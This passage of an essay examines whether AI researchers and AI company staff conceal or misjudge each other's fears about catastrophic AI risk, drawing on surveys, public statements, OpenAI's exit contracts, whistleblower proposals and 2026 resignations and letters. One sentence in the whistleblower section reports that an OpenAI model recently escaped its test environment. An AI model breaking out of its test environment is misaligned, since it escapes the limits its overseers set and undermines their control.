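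The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked about extinction from AI advances in general, but 10 per cent when it asked about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Grace mentions a separate study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". A researcher who answers "5 per cent" may be alarmed or may just be unwilling to rule extinction out.

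AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later was still describing the results as "coming soon".

Smaller studies have found more concern among people closer to the subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, Field's team had invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and found another ten participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The result therefore describes people who already had a reason to think about the question. Field had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those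 invited, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone can agree with that without being very worried.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a stronger position than giving extinction a 5 per cent chance, although researchers could also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misinformation.

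All these results concern first-order beliefs, meaning what researchers themselves think. They suggest that researchers have a fair amount of worry they could hide, much of it mild, but they can't show that researchers misjudge what their colleagues think.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that produced today's language models. In May and June 2022, 480 people gave their views on disputed statements and predicted how many others would agree. The main analysis used the 327 who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues.

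Researchers made some large mistakes in predicting their colleagues' views. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47 per cent. Hedging towards 50 can't plausibly explain this, because to get from 17 to 47 researchers would have to give their own impression a weight of only 0.09, as if they knew almost nothing about their colleagues. A better explanation is that the believers in scaling were conspicuous because their large models were attracting much of the attention, so other researchers mistook a prominent minority for nearly half the field.

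Researchers who overestimate how many colleagues believe in scaling might also overestimate how many fear its results, because people who expect rapid progress are often more worried about where it will lead. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent). The error on scaling therefore doesn't imply that researchers underestimated their colleagues' worry.

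About 36 per cent of respondents to the metasurvey agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Many outsiders would find that share surprisingly large, but it is still a minority, so on this question there was no hidden majority of worried researchers, whatever respondents guessed about each other. At most, the worried researchers could have underestimated how many others shared their view. The biggest mismatches that Michael and colleagues highlight in their summary concern scaling, benchmarks, linguistic structure and the value of other sciences, rather than catastrophe.

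If people hedge with the same weight of 0.6 as before, those with an accurate impression would guess about 42 per cent. An average guess a little above 36 per cent would therefore not suggest that alarmists were distorting researchers' impressions, but one well below 36 would be good evidence that researchers underestimated their colleagues' worry, because hedging pushes guesses up.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, used a similar design in 2024. It surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, and had them predict how their community would answer. They misjudged each other on some matters, including how highly the community values intelligence. This shows that even people in a small field who constantly write about their disagreements can misjudge their colleagues' views. The survey is poor evidence about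 hidden worry, such as that of a machine-learning engineer who keeps quiet in a product team, because alignment researchers work on AI risk for a living and their colleagues know it.

Asking experts how other experts will answer can also be a way to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked the panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute at first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, as a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out, and later corrected the wording. The figure doesn't measure a perception gap either, because the experts were predicting what their colleagues would conclude from events that hadn't yet happened.

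There are some hints that people overestimate how much AI researchers worry. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers live in a world where superintelligence is their main concern. That would be badly wrong for the researchers in the UCL survey, although it may be right about the people the founder knows. Public events could also make AI researchers seem far more alarmed than they are, if people take the audience as typical of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean in Grace's survey.

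These hints come from one remark and one self-selected audience, so they don't establish that overestimation is common. The better evidence, from the metasurvey and AE Studio, covers language researchers in 2022 and alignment researchers in 2024. Neither survey was designed to measure how well the staff of a leading AI company judge their colleagues' worries.

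## Public statements and silence among AI company staff

Surveys provide little evidence about how accurately AI company staff judge each other's views, but there are public records in the form of signed statements, exit contracts and resignation posts. These include clear cases of people who kept quiet about their worries. They mostly gave reasons to do with employers and money rather than what colleagues would think.

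### A sentence with 350 names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement urging the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. No one from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

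The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in its introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, came close to describing pluralistic ignorance when he told Roose that even people in AI commonly and wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", although many would express concern in private. In remarks that Cheddar published, he added that many of these people had been "silently speaking among each other". But people who discuss a worry with each other know that they are not alone, so some of them may have been hiding their views from outsiders rather than misjudging their colleagues.

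A signed list could correct second-order beliefs. Suppose an engineer worries about extinction and thinks hardly anyone else at the company does, then finds the chief executive and two teammates on the list. Because they signed publicly, the engineer can't dismiss their concern as a rumour, and now thinks that more colleagues are worried. The engineer also knows that the rest of the team has seen the list, and that a remark about extinction at lunch will no longer sound eccentric. If the engineer signs too, colleagues who read the list later will see one more name they recognise.

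The organisers first shared the statement with a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks said the organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the exact risks, or what to do about them, could all sign.

The list can't show what share of the field agrees. O'Donovan's team found almost 100,000 AI researchers to invite to their survey, and 350 people would be about a third of 1 per cent of them. The others may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the statement. It is also hard to tell from a signature how worried someone is, since a person who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance could sign as readily as one who gives it a 50 per cent chance. An employee whose chief executive has signed may also sign for reasons other than worry.

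Critics thought the list itself misled people about the field. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that public debate was treating existential risk as the dominant view of AI, although it had been a "fringe topic" at a leading machine-learning conference earlier that month. Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, said that most researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were overreacting. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought social pressure worked against researchers who study AI's present harms, the opposite of what Hendrycks described. Others doubted the signatories' motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype".

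In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng (2023) repeated the computer scientist Chris Manning's remark that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and don't share the views of the loud people worried about extinction. Manning and Hendrycks made opposite claims about what quiet researchers think, and neither offered a count. The survey that Grace's team ran later that year gives each of them some support, because its median estimate of 5 per cent is too high for a field that sees no danger and too low for one in which most researchers secretly expect disaster.

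Hooker also reported that the few researchers who discussed existential threats at the conference felt marginalised because they were in the minority. They may have been a small minority, as they believed, but Hooker would have seen the same thing if many others there had been worried and said nothing.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

Hinton had left Google that same month, saying he wanted to speak more freely about AI's dangers. A year later, in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Piper wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.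 For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, called this embarrassing and denied having known about it. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents cast doubt on the denial, because Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

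On 23 May OpenAI reversed its policy and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove the language from future exit papers and to release former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

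Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. A former colleague who signed and then said nothing was not necessarily mistaken about anyone's opinions. That person could have known that half the company was worried and still have decided that a public remark wasn't worth losing $2 million.

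The secrecy of the agreements could nevertheless have caused pluralistic ignorance among other people. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* observes that the agreements kept hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and kept many current employees from realising this. An employee who watched worried colleagues leave without complaint might reasonably have concluded that they weren't so worried after all.

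The post's title alludes to the "warrant canary", a sentence on a company's website saying that the company has never had to hand over client data under a secret warrant. If such a warrant arrives, the company can't mention it, but it can delete the sentence. Former employees can do something similar by announcing that they are free to criticise OpenAI. If they then say nothing, listeners know that a contract isn't the reason. When the post appeared, few had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

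### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Some also feared retaliation.

The signatories asked companies to adopt four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by withholding vested benefits. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets. Finally, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels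 had failed.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

Five former OpenAI employees signed by name soon after the company lifted its threat, so the threat may well have held some of them back. But the timing is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo had refused the agreement despite the threat and the press was already paying attention. Two other former OpenAI employees still withheld their names, perhaps because they doubted the company's promise or feared for their prospects elsewhere.

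The letter's signatories also complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, whereas many AI risks don't involve breaking the law. That August, the US senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about a complaint OpenAI whistleblowers had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024) worried that such agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

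California has since passed SB 53, a law that protects some AI safety disclosures. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it applies only if the feared catastrophe would involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects and weakened its safeguards.

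Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection nationwide, covering employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither proposal had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them that August. They noted that an employee who warned the government that a model might escape its test environment, as an OpenAI model recently had, could not be sure of any protection.

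Even a good whistleblower law would leave some fears in place. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can hardly tell who is right, and those colleagues may become more cautious either way. Whistleblower laws also cover reports of danger, so they offer much less to an engineer who has no secret to disclose but wants to tell the team that the company's plans are frightening.

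### More than a thousand signatures

By 2026 many more employees were willing to sign their names. In July, 1,171 employees of several leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that nearly 1,400 people had signed by September. They described the letter as a call to regulate the industry and slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so.

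Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures make the statement better at spreading common knowledge, because everyone at those companies can see that senior leaders are concerned. They also make the statement weaker evidence that staff will speak against their employer's wishes. Like the 2023 list, it doesn't show how many employees had the chance to sign and chose not to.

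John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety had wanted people to know that others were worried, whereas Schulman wanted them to know that others saw a need to act together. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained why that matters, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Correcting companies' beliefs about each other's fears would not solve that problem, because a company that slows down alone falls behind even if it knows its rivals are also afraid.

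### Resignations, petitions and leaks

In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, agreed, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at under 10 per cent over the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan for avoiding the dangers of superintelligence. Hubinger later pointed out that, according to the company's own risk report, present systems were unlikely to gain that kind of power. Anthropic told Gold and colleagues that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

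Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Within days, sources told the news site Semafor that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

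Coxon later told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making plans for a disaster and some were thinking of buying property in the countryside. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) also reports sceptical responses. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly dismissed the warnings outright. Coxon can report first-hand what some colleagues said, but can't speak for people who never raised the subject. Hubinger's figure is alarming, but much lower than the "strong chance" that Coxon gave of humanity ending if AI development didn't slow down soon.

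Worry about AI was no secret at Anthropic. People who were uneasy about safety at OpenAI had founded the company, and its chief executive had signed both statements. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's more awkward charge that Anthropic thought itself the only responsible AI company and was therefore racing to build superintelligence first. An employee there could talk freely about extinction and still hesitate to say that Anthropic was making it more likely. A survey limited to the size of the risk would not detect that hesitation.

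In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff had petitioned managers to drop a non-disparagement agreement that applied even after they left. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against former staff. It had begun removing the term from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee suspected that the unenforceable clause was meant "to basically intimidate people". If so, some staff may have stayed silent because they overestimated the penalty. They would have misjudged the company rather than their colleagues, and a clear promise from Google could correct that.

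Later that month, the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that Axios drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. That is enough to show that the fear was not confined to a few people who had resigned, but not how many employees shared it, particularly as worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

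OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. The sources described open arguments inside both companies, so by then at least some employees knew that colleagues shared their fears.

### Promising to act only if others do

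A proposal on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026 suggested a conditional pledge to address the fear of acting alone. The pledge would bind the people who make it only once enough of their colleagues had joined.

Such a pledge could restart the kind of chain reaction that Kuran and Granovetter described. In the earlier group of ten, one person spoke unprompted and nobody followed, because the next two were each waiting for two others. Suppose these three join a pledge that takes effect once it has three members. Each then knows that two others will speak, so all three do. The person waiting for three speakers joins them, followed by the person waiting for four, and so on until all ten have spoken.

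The pledge can work whether or not people have misjudged their colleagues. Someone who wrongly expects few others to join can still sign at little risk if the organisers keep the names private until the pledge takes effect. Signing as a group also gives some protection against an employer, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a hundred. But the pledge doesn't cancel a contract or restore anyone's equity. If it fails publicly, people may conclude that few colleagues are worried, even if many were worried but didn't sign because they thought the threshold was too low to protect them.

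The public record shows that some employees held back, partly because of contracts, money and fear of retaliation. It doesn't show how many were worried and said nothing. Apart from remarks such as Hendrycks's, it contains hardly any direct evidence of what employees believed about each other's views. The organisers of the 2023 and 2026 statements could have collected some by asking each person, before showing them the list of signatories, how many colleagues they expected to find on it.
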